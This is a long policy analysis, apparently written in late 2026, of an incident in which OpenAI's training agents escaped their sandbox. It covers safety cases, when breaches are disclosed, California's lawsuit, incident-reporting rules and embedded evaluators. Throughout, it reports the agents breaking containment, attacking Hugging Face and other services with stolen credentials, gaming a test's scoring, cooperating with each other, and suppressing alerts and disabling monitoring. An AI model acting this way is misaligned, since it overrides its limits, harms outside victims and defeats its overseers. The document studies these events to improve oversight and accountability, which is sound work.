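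According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines also say that developers should use checkpoints from the latest training runs to attack their sandboxes, keep agents' records in storage that nobody can rewrite, and pause a run automatically after a serious alert. Mowshowitz's summary adds that staff should record dissent, that the research lead, head of safety and chief scientist should approve a run, and that the company should be able to return to an earlier state. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to later use of a model by staff or customers.

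After a breach, a safety case would have to address what went wrong as well as the risks of the next run. The restart of 7 July fell well short of this standard.

| What the case would have to show | The position on 7 July |
|---|---|
| The developer understands the cause | Leaders of the response did not know how the agents were cooperating |
| The intruder has no way back | OpenAI had rebuilt the service and cancelled credentials, but it had another exploitable flaw |
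| The model is fit to run | The prototype's training had rewarded cheating and probing, which OpenAI established only later |
| Containment withstands a deliberate attack | Agents got out again within about a day |
| Staff can stop the run in time | When the next alert came, on 19 July, it took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests |

The third line is the hardest to establish. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has begun assessing OpenAI's models against four claims that suggest what the evidence might look like. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the claims are that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The prototype would have failed a similar test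 on the first claim because its training rewarded it for getting around controls.

Testing alone can't establish that a dangerous behaviour is absent. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 attempts. But a model that failed at that rate would still misbehave about 1,000 times in a million tasks. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real work and that the model behaves no better when it recognises a test. These limits make evidence about what training rewarded especially important.

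Established engineering methods may not transfer easily. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system they are responsible for, and that they miss risks if they draw it too tightly. At OpenAI, for example, a safety case that covered only the sandbox would have left out the shared service through which agents escaped. Long also notes that safety engineers usually consider intended use rather than deliberate attack. After July, a developer has to assume that the system inside the boundary may attack the boundary.

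Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's guidelines would be a great improvement if the company followed them fully, but would still not make an adequate case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count an attempt to break out as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it. That rule would be useful for deciding when to restart. A blocked attempt is evidence that the sandbox works, but also that the model has a problem, which a developer would miss if it recorded only successful escapes.

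## When a breach is disclosed, and to whom

A developer that records every attempted escape still has to decide whom to tell. Some people need a warning within hours to protect themselves, while others can't do much with the news and lose little by hearing it later. OpenAI told a software company about a serious flaw on 6 July 2026, told Hugging Face on 20 July that OpenAI's agents had probably attacked it, and told the public the next day.

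### Who needs to know

Apart from the legal deadlines, the timings below are a judgement about how quickly each group could use the information.

| Audience | What they need | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Affected outsiders | The accounts, credentials and machines involved, the dates, and a person to call | Within hours, even if the cause is unclear |
| Makers of flawed software | Enough detail to reproduce the flaw | Within a day |
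| Police and security agencies | Traces of the intruder and a list of what it took | Within a day if the intruder is still active or has copied weights |
| Regulators | The facts that the law asks for, then corrections | By the legal deadline |
| Other developers | Signs of the attack and the kind of weakness behind it | Within days, privately at first |
| Customers | Whether the breach affected their data, and what to change | As soon as they can do something useful |
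| The public | What happened, what harm it did and what nobody knows yet | Within days, with a full account later |

The first people to notify are affected outsiders, because they can cancel credentials and check their own records. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI said its agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four outside services during the attack, and a few more accounts during other tests. It promised to keep notifying the services' owners directly.

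A public account can leave some victims unnamed. OpenAI's technical report identifies one affected service only as "Organization 1" but names Modal, a cloud company. Modal confirmed that the agents had broken into a customer's application but not into its own platform.

A flaw in widely used software endangers every company that runs it, so its maker also needs to be told quickly. OpenAI reported the first serious flaw in its shared service to JFrog, which makes the software, the day after confirming that agents had taken over the service.

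After a breach, customers mainly need to know what to do. On 16 July, Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for recent activity, before it knew whether the intruder had reached any customer data. The advice took a few minutes to follow and made sense whoever the attacker was. Hugging Face later said that the intruder had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

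### The case for speed

Hugging Face published its notice three days after the agents' last action. It didn't know which model was behind the attack, so it couldn't contact those responsible privately. A public notice can reach people the victim can't identify, and this one reached OpenAI within a day. But OpenAI replied as a customer, asking whether the intruder had taken any of its data.

The companies discovered OpenAI's part in the attack on 20 July by matching stolen credentials, after OpenAI warned a victim and asked for the credentials to be revoked. Willison (2026) reconstructs the exchange in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, using OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in August.

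This is better evidence for quick private warnings than for quick public ones. OpenAI would probably have written to Hugging Face about the credentials even if Hugging Face had published nothing. The public notice helped OpenAI's staff recognise what the match meant, but Hugging Face could have explained that in its reply.

Hugging Face's investigators found the name of an OpenAI server, though it isn't clear when. If they had it by 17 July and the two companies had exchanged more detail that day, OpenAI could have traced the attack two days before its agents read 956 of its own secrets. A company that asks a victim "are we affected?" should therefore include a list of its own servers and accounts, so that the victim can search for them.

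Developers should also pass on smaller warnings. In May, other OpenAI agents used access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and set up a small project on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, but the July agents also started with exposed user credentials. If OpenAI had recognised the activity in May and reported it, Hugging Face would have had a reason to look for exposed tokens weeks before the attack.

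### The case for delay

The best reason to withhold a detail is that it would reveal a flaw nobody has fixed. OpenAI's first public notice did not name the software its agents had exploited, but OpenAI named it a week later, after reporting the flaw to JFrog. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, but only seven if attackers are already using it. The limit is shorter then because users who don't know about a flaw can't disconnect the software or watch for attacks. OpenAI had stopped the only attackers it knew of, so a short delay did little harm.

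The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that OpenAI also did not disclose what data its agents had accessed or how long they had access before anyone noticed. An unpatched flaw does not justify withholding either fact. OpenAI may not have known them yet, in which case it could have said so.

Publicity can also harm an ongoing investigation. An early announcement about the conference-room recorder in October might have warned off whoever planted it. Police sometimes ask a company to delay disclosure for this reason. When a developer announces a theft of weights, the thief learns that it has been noticed, and possible buyers learn that a copy exists.

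Attackers can learn what works from a detailed account of a breach. Hugging Face sensibly waited until it had closed the intruder's route in, then described it in general terms. OpenAI published its detailed report on 26 August, five weeks after its first notice.

Early accounts are also often incomplete. The Record noted that the two companies described the attack differently. Hugging Face said it began with a malicious dataset, while OpenAI emphasised stolen credentials and an unknown flaw. According to OpenAI's later report, the agents had used all of these. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that correcting an account does not mean public reporting has failed, as long as the company dates its corrections instead of quietly rewriting the page. Both companies published early and corrected their accounts later, which seems better than waiting until they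 had a final version.

Most of these reasons apply to particular details or audiences. For example, a company can tell a victim which credentials to cancel without publicly disclosing how the intruder got them.

### Three slower disclosures

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from employees' discussions of its technology. OpenAI's executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, but they did not tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times made the breach public in July 2024. According to the newspaper, the executives saw no need for an announcement because the hacker had taken nothing belonging to customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

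Those are reasonable grounds for not alarming customers, who had nothing to change, but weaker grounds for not telling the FBI, which was better placed than OpenAI to judge who the hacker was. Other developers used similar messaging systems and, if told, could have checked their own. OpenAI treated all three alike because it was thinking mainly about customers.

The second case involves Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the government on 10 September. A hearing on the matter took place in October, about four months after the intrusion.

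The Australian government therefore heard about the access at least ten days after OpenAI discovered it, and at least ten weeks after it happened. OpenAI was reviewing a lot of old agent activity that summer, and it may have wanted to confirm what it had found before reporting it. But a website's owner can often help confirm what happened, because it has its own records of who visited and what they took. The owner may also have to warn people whose information is at risk, which it can't start doing until someone tells it about the access.

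On 16 September, six days after notifying Australia, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents. The company promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to a Reuters report carried by Mint in *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. That is a better rule for public reports than OpenAI's approach in 2023, but victims still need to hear about an incident before the public does.

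In the third case, Anthropic announced on 30 July 2026 that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests dating back to April. The announcement came nine days after OpenAI's first notice about Hugging Face. The timing suggests that the notice prompted Anthropic to search its old tests. If so, the incidents went unreported for three to four months because nobody had looked for them, not because Anthropic had decided to keep quiet.

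The strongest argument for telling the public as well as the victim is that it gives other developers a reason to check their records. A private message from OpenAI to Hugging Face would have protected Hugging Face but would not have prompted those checks.

### California's suit against OpenAI

OpenAI's disclosure in July brought legal demands within two weeks. On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general asked OpenAI to keep all relevant records and protect whistleblowers. They also told it to stop the tests that had led to the attack until it showed that it could run them safely. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena, a legal demand for information. California served its own on 30 September. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena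 as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it oversees. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the filing runs to 31 pages. It makes two legal claims:

- Unfair competition. California prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing, and let its agents enter other people's systems without permission.
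- Public nuisance. This covers conduct that interferes with rights shared by a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state argues that unsafe testing is not useful enough to society to justify the danger it creates for companies, public bodies and people online.

The complaint's most important allegation about disclosure, as Xinhua reports it, is that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI itself reported these incidents to the state, and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that briefly reached a forbidden website might count as one incident, as the attack on Hugging Face does.

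The state also says that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), relaying a CyberScoop report, quotes the complaint's claim that OpenAI sent "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and heavily edited messages.

OpenAI denies obstructing the inquiry. It says it briefed the attorney general's office several times and has not found another incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He also said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *California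 Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*).

Both sides could be partly right. OpenAI has published far more about the July attack than companies usually publish about their security failures, but the public can't learn about other incidents from a detailed report on one. If OpenAI made misleading statements, similar problems at other developers would not excuse them. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

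The state wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged violations and remove the danger to the public. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says this would mean introducing monitoring and secure testing environments. The state also wants OpenAI to return any money it obtained improperly, give up any profits from the alleged violations, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

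If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. It could be much larger, because California courts have in other cases counted each misleading communication as a separate violation. The court order would probably matter more than the penalty. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford University, told Myrow that the suit could also produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side can demand evidence from the other. Myrow adds that a settlement before trial could prevent that account from emerging.

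### What developers have to report

California sued under general laws rather than SB 53, its frontier AI law. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. The main reporting rules differ mostly in their definitions of an incident.

| Rule | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report | Does it cover theft of weights with no visible harm? |
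|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Access to, tampering with or theft of weights that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, police or another public safety body | No |
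| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Largely the same as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Probably not |
| EU AI Act, reporting duty in force since August 2025 | Incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or violations of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Probably not |
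| EU Code of Practice, for companies that signed its safety chapter | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights | Two days for critical infrastructure, five for cybersecurity breaches, ten for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The same as under the Act | Yes, if the breach is serious |
| US securities rules, in force since December 2023 | Unauthorised activity on a listed company's systems that endangers its systems or data and is material to investors | Four business days after the company decides that the incident is material | Investors, through a public filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission | Only if it is material |

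SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and fell far short of that threshold. The clause on deception fits the attack most closely. It applies only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A developer has a lot of room to decide that an incident does not qualify.

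If a foreign intelligence agency copied the weights of a developer's best model and used them quietly, California's SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until someone died or was injured as a result. By then the connection might be impossible to prove, and officials would have lost the time they needed to warn likely victims. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, would have required developers to report a theft of weights if it clearly increased the risk of serious harm. Later amendments brought the text close to SB 53.

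Privacy law is much stricter about far smaller losses. If the same agency took a list of European customers' names and addresses, the developer would normally have to tell a data protection authority within 72 hours.

The EU code has the best rules for reporting stolen weights. A developer that signed it must make an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. This schedule works even when the developer is still unsure what happened, because the first report can be short.

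The code also covers cyberattacks by a model. OpenAI signed the code and recognised its part in the July attack on 20 July, so it would probably have had until 25 July to report. The main model complicates this because it was an internal prototype, and the EU's rules focus on models that companies offer in Europe. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part. OpenAI published its first notice on 21 July, so the five-day limit was not unreasonable.

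The securities rules would cover the theft of a leading model if investors would consider the theft important, as they surely would if the model earned the company much of its money. But the rules apply only to listed companies, such as Google's parent, Alphabet. In August, Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) described OpenAI as heading for a stock-market listing, which would make it subject to the rules.

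These rules take some account of the case for delay. A company must describe the nature, scope, timing and likely effects of the breach, but it can leave out technical details if publishing them would hinder its response. The US attorney general can also postpone a filing, initially for up to 30 days, if publication would endanger national security or public safety. However, the four days start only when the company decides that the breach is material. It must decide without unreasonable delay, but a company that doesn't want to publish has an incentive to keep investigating.

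The largest gap in the reporting rules is the theft of algorithmic secrets. If a hacker repeated the 2023 breach of OpenAI's messages today, neither state's law would require a report, because no model weights were taken and nobody was hurt. The EU code might require one, if officials considered the breach serious and related to a model. A developer could lose years of research to a rival country without a clear duty to tell any government, unless it was a listed company or had a separate obligation, for example under a defence contract.

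### Whether penalties encourage reporting

A fine for failing to report encourages honesty only if hiding the incident would cost more than reporting it. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $10 million in legal fees, lost business and delayed work. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report, so a developer that cared only about money would hide the incident even if it was certain to be caught. Smaller frontier developers also have to report, but the fines don't apply to them. New York's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

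Since August 2026, the EU has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million. If the developer expected the maximum fine, reporting a breach would be cheaper than concealing it whenever the chance of being caught was above about 1.7%. Real fines are usually below the maximum, which would raise that threshold, but the penalty is still large enough to give developers a reason to report.

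A developer that conceals a breach also risks having employees leak the story, as happened with the 2023 breach, and customers may be angrier about the secrecy than about the breach. The attorneys general's demand that OpenAI protect whistleblowers is useful because it makes discovery more likely without raising the fines.

A developer can also avoid having to report an incident by not looking for it. California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that keeps poor records and never reviews old tests may have nothing to report. Anthropic found its April incidents because it searched for them. Under a reporting rule alone, not searching would have been legally safer. A reporting rule therefore needs to be paired with a requirement that developers keep records and check them.

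The California suit could make developers more or less open about incidents, depending on whether the court punishes misleading statements or treats a long list of recorded incidents as proof of carelessness. Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI. The company supplied the figure of more than 80 incidents, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's October disclosure about agents suppressing alerts and disabling monitoring. A lawyer at another developer might conclude that their own company should count fewer things as incidents and write less down. But the state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, and that accusation would be harder to make if OpenAI had published all of them.

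AI regulators could give developers a reason to report embarrassing escapes by waiving fines for incidents reported on time, while still letting victims claim compensation and still punishing false statements. American aviation has a similar arrangement. Since the 1970s, NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots can report their mistakes. The aviation regulator generally won't punish a pilot for an unintentional violation reported within ten days, though this doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

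SB 53 already offers some protection. It exempts incident reports from California's public records law and, from 2027, requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish an anonymised summary every year. But few incidents meet SB 53's definition, so the summaries may contain very little.

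## What restores trust after a breach

Whether people trust a developer depends on what they rely on it for, and each group needs different evidence. Officials can learn from an anonymised summary how often AI agents escape, but a company deciding whether it is safe to reconnect to a particular developer needs evidence about that developer.

| Who | What they rely on | Evidence they could check |
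|---|---|---|
| Partners, such as Hugging Face | The developer's systems won't endanger theirs | Results from outside experts who attacked the repaired systems |
| Customers | The developer handles their data as it promised | Logs of who opened their data, to compare with the developer's notices |
| Governments | The developer's reports are complete | Original records, and accounts from victims and employees |
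| The public | The developer will hold back when a test or model is too dangerous | Limits the developer set in advance, and findings by people free to criticise it |

The public has the hardest time judging whether to trust a company again. A company shows restraint only when it gives up something valuable. OpenAI did this when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release, and that is better evidence than a promise. But most people could not check how dangerous the model was, or whether OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait.

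A breach can also damage trust in a company that did nothing wrong. On 29 July, Hugging Face changed its account of the attack to clarify that the agents had not broken into the cloud company Modal itself. Fortune notes that Hugging Face made the change quietly, so people who read the first version may never have seen it.

### CrowdStrike's work for OpenAI

In the first days of its response, OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the agents had done in OpenAI's network and at Hugging Face, and how they had affected other companies. OpenAI says its outside advisers also helped identify changes to make to its technology, policies and procedures.

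CrowdStrike can examine records that partners never see, so its judgement could be valuable. But OpenAI describes the work only in general terms, and it hired CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers. American companies often hire investigators this way because it can keep the findings out of court, although judges don't always allow this. In 2020, one ordered the bank Capital One to give customers who were suing it an investigator's report on its data breach. Partners may be reassured that OpenAI hired experienced investigators, but they can't check the investigators' conclusions.

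### The METR and Redwood Research review

OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risks, to examine how its agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and took no payment, though OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of model usage for the analysis. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board.

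OpenAI had planned only a two-day visit. At first the reviewers had about 285 records, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI invited them back twice to deal with gaps in the data, and on the third visit it gave them a much fuller set. The reviewers then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They estimated that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the message board's activity that week. This check was important because reviewers who see only what a company selects can't tell what is missing.

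The review supported OpenAI's account of which models took part. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal prototype and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents' records also supported Hugging Face's statement that it cut them off on 13 July. The reviewers added that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The reviewers concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, and that many were already confident their tasks had no solution. OpenAI had described a different motive in its first notice, where it said its models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test. A repair that only kept the answers off the internet would therefore not have removed the agents' main reason to attack.

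OpenAI and the reviewers had agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had added about whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour. The reviewers thought it did. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be attacked in the intended way, and an impossible task pushes an agent to look for other ways to pass. This finding is useful to any developer that runs the test, but it also draws attention away from OpenAI's failure to contain its agents.

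The agreement left out the questions that matter most to a partner. The reviewers did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the planned repairs would work. OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). The formal scope began on 26 June, but almost all the evidence came from that one week in July, so the reviewers couldn't judge the warnings that OpenAI missed in May and June, or the intrusion into its own systems on 19 July.

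The reviewers also couldn't run the prototype, which OpenAI had locked away, or search OpenAI's systems themselves. They didn't see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, so their review doesn't confirm it.

The three reviewers had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. It made mistakes that they took some time to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. Wijk and colleagues said they could not rule out that it had misled them. A second opinion from another company's model would have helped. Sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor would have been difficult, but the reviewers could perhaps have run an open-weight model on OpenAI's computers, as Hugging Face did on its own.

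OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the review. It also suggested changes to the structure, emphasis and tone. The reviewers were allowed to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and they said it had not, except where they noted otherwise. These terms were better than the ones METR had in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to METR (2026).

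### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders often tested a model only when it was finished and about to go on sale. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It recommends placing evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this in September 2026, and Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would do the same.

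Anthropic began first. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" by 15 October, and METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting company Accenture.

Accenture is a less convincing choice because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic is also paying Accenture directly for its work.

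OpenAI announced four pilot projects on 16 November. Mowshowitz sets out their terms, which include these limits:

| Evaluator | What it examines | One limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
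| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

This is much less than an employee can see. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the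 relationships over time.

Employees may hesitate to speak freely to outside evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But an employee who finds Balesni's account plausible has a reason to say less to evaluators such as METR or Apollo.

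The companies and evaluators have also argued about publication. In early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Both companies feared that evaluators would leak trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said the account did not describe all its discussions and that evaluators it had already worked with control their own conclusions. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information.

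Apollo's November agreement with OpenAI gives fairly strong protection to unfavourable findings. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal.

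All four OpenAI projects are about how models behave and whether OpenAI would notice misbehaviour. None tests how well OpenAI would protect its model weights from theft, so a partner that wants to know whether OpenAI's network is secure will learn little from them. According to Mowshowitz, none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments either.

The companies' other main commitment is the accord that Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers signed at the White House in September. It calls for each company to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the work of its four evaluators, which OpenAI counts towards the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord is voluntary, but Illinois has gone further with a law on audits. A company can't abandon a legal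 duty as easily as a promise, though partners will learn little from an audit unless the auditor can examine the systems that failed.

By early December, both companies had agreements in place, but there was little evidence to judge them by. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published on 13 November, describes a six-week project, which could not finish before late December. Apollo's team of six has four months, so it will probably finish in March 2027 at the earliest.

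### Three older breaches

Other companies have had to regain trust after losing something that many people depended on.

| Company | What others relied on | Delay | Known cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Certificates that prove a website is genuine | 41 days between its discovery of the breach and public exposure | The whole business, which its parent had bought that January for about €10 million | Bankruptcy |
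| RSA, 2011 | Devices that generate login codes | 81 days between its announcement and a broad offer to replace the devices | About $66 million in one quarter | RSA kept most of its business |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Keys that protect customers' email accounts | 25 days between a customer's warning and public disclosure | No published figure | A public inquiry and a large security programme |

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates, which web browsers use to tell a real site from an imitation. An intruder got in on 17 June 2011 and issued at least 531 false certificates, according to Fox-IT, the security company that investigated the breach for the Dutch government. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July and cancelled the false certificates it found, but did not tell the public. It missed one for Google, which someone used to spy on people in Iran. Fox-IT traced that certificate to about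 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all Iranian.

The certificate became public knowledge on 29 August, and the main browser makers soon stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said it did so because DigiNotar had not notified it, nobody knew the full extent of the breach, and attackers were already using the false certificates. The Dutch government at first continued to trust the certificates DigiNotar issued for official websites, but stopped within days because Fox-IT could not rule out false ones among them. DigiNotar went bankrupt on 20 September. The accounting firm PwC had previously audited it against a European standard for certificate companies.

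RSA made SecurID, a small device that shows a new login code every minute. The device calculates each code from a secret number, so a thief who learns the number can calculate the codes too. On 17 March 2011, RSA announced that an intruder had taken information related to SecurID, but did not say exactly what. It said the information would not by itself allow a successful direct attack on customers. In May, attackers used the stolen information to try to break into Lockheed Martin, an American defence company. On 6 June, RSA confirmed this and offered replacement devices to customers who used SecurID mainly to protect company networks and trade secrets.

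Replacing the devices worked because it made the stolen numbers useless, but for almost 12 weeks customers had to judge their risk without knowing what the thief had. If RSA had offered replacements in March, it would probably have paid about as much, and Lockheed Martin would have had more warning.

In 2023, hackers linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations. The US State Department discovered the intrusion partly because it paid extra for detailed logs of who had opened its messages, and it warned Microsoft on 16 June. Microsoft later gave more customers these logs at no extra charge, which let them check for intruders themselves.

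The US government asked the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, to investigate. In its April 2024 report, the board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also found that Microsoft's public explanation of how the hackers probably got the key, published in September 2023, was inaccurate. Microsoft had told the board this by November but didn't correct the public version until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. Microsoft still did not know how the hackers got the key.

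Microsoft accepted responsibility and said 16 of the board's 25 recommendations applied to it. It tied part of senior executives' pay to security and assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the work. But the repairs were slow. In April 2025, about 17 months after the programme began, Microsoft reported that five of its 28 objectives were nearly complete. During those months, Russian state hackers also broke into its senior leaders' email.

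These cases suggest that early warnings and an investigator who can contradict the company help restore trust, but they differ from the theft of an AI model. RSA could replace its devices and Microsoft could cancel its key, whereas a developer whose model weights are stolen can only try to convince people that it will protect the next model better.

The July attack differs from all three because the intruders were the developer's own agents. RSA's customers had to judge whether RSA could keep spies out, but Hugging Face also has to judge which tests OpenAI will choose to run.

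Nobody can withdraw trust from an AI developer as quickly as the browser makers withdrew it from DigiNotar. Many of Microsoft's customers could not easily leave because they had built their daily work around its products. Companies that build products on an AI model may be in a similar position, so steady sales after a breach are weak evidence that customers trust the developer.

### Can a company buy back its reputation?

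OpenAI chose the reviewers of the July attack, the week they studied and the questions they answered. Critics can fairly object that a company with this much control may win praise for openness without becoming more secure. Evaluators also need the company's permission to return, which gives them a reason to be lenient. DigiNotar collapsed despite its audit, and OpenAI's next escape came less than four weeks after the two detailed reports in August.

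Defenders of the reports can argue that other companies learned from them. Developers now know that unsolvable tasks can lead agents towards an attack, and that investigating one week of agent activity can take $400,000 worth of AI analysis. By reporting flaws to JFrog, OpenAI helped it fix software that others use. According to The Decoder, METR has used the incident to argue that developers should record all such misbehaviour and have the worst cases investigated more deeply, ideally by independent researchers.

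But these lessons would help other companies even if OpenAI ignored them, so publishing them is useful but gives little reason to trust the company that did so. To trust the repairs, people need someone to test them. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in the safeguards of GPT-5.5, an earlier model, but that the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final version.

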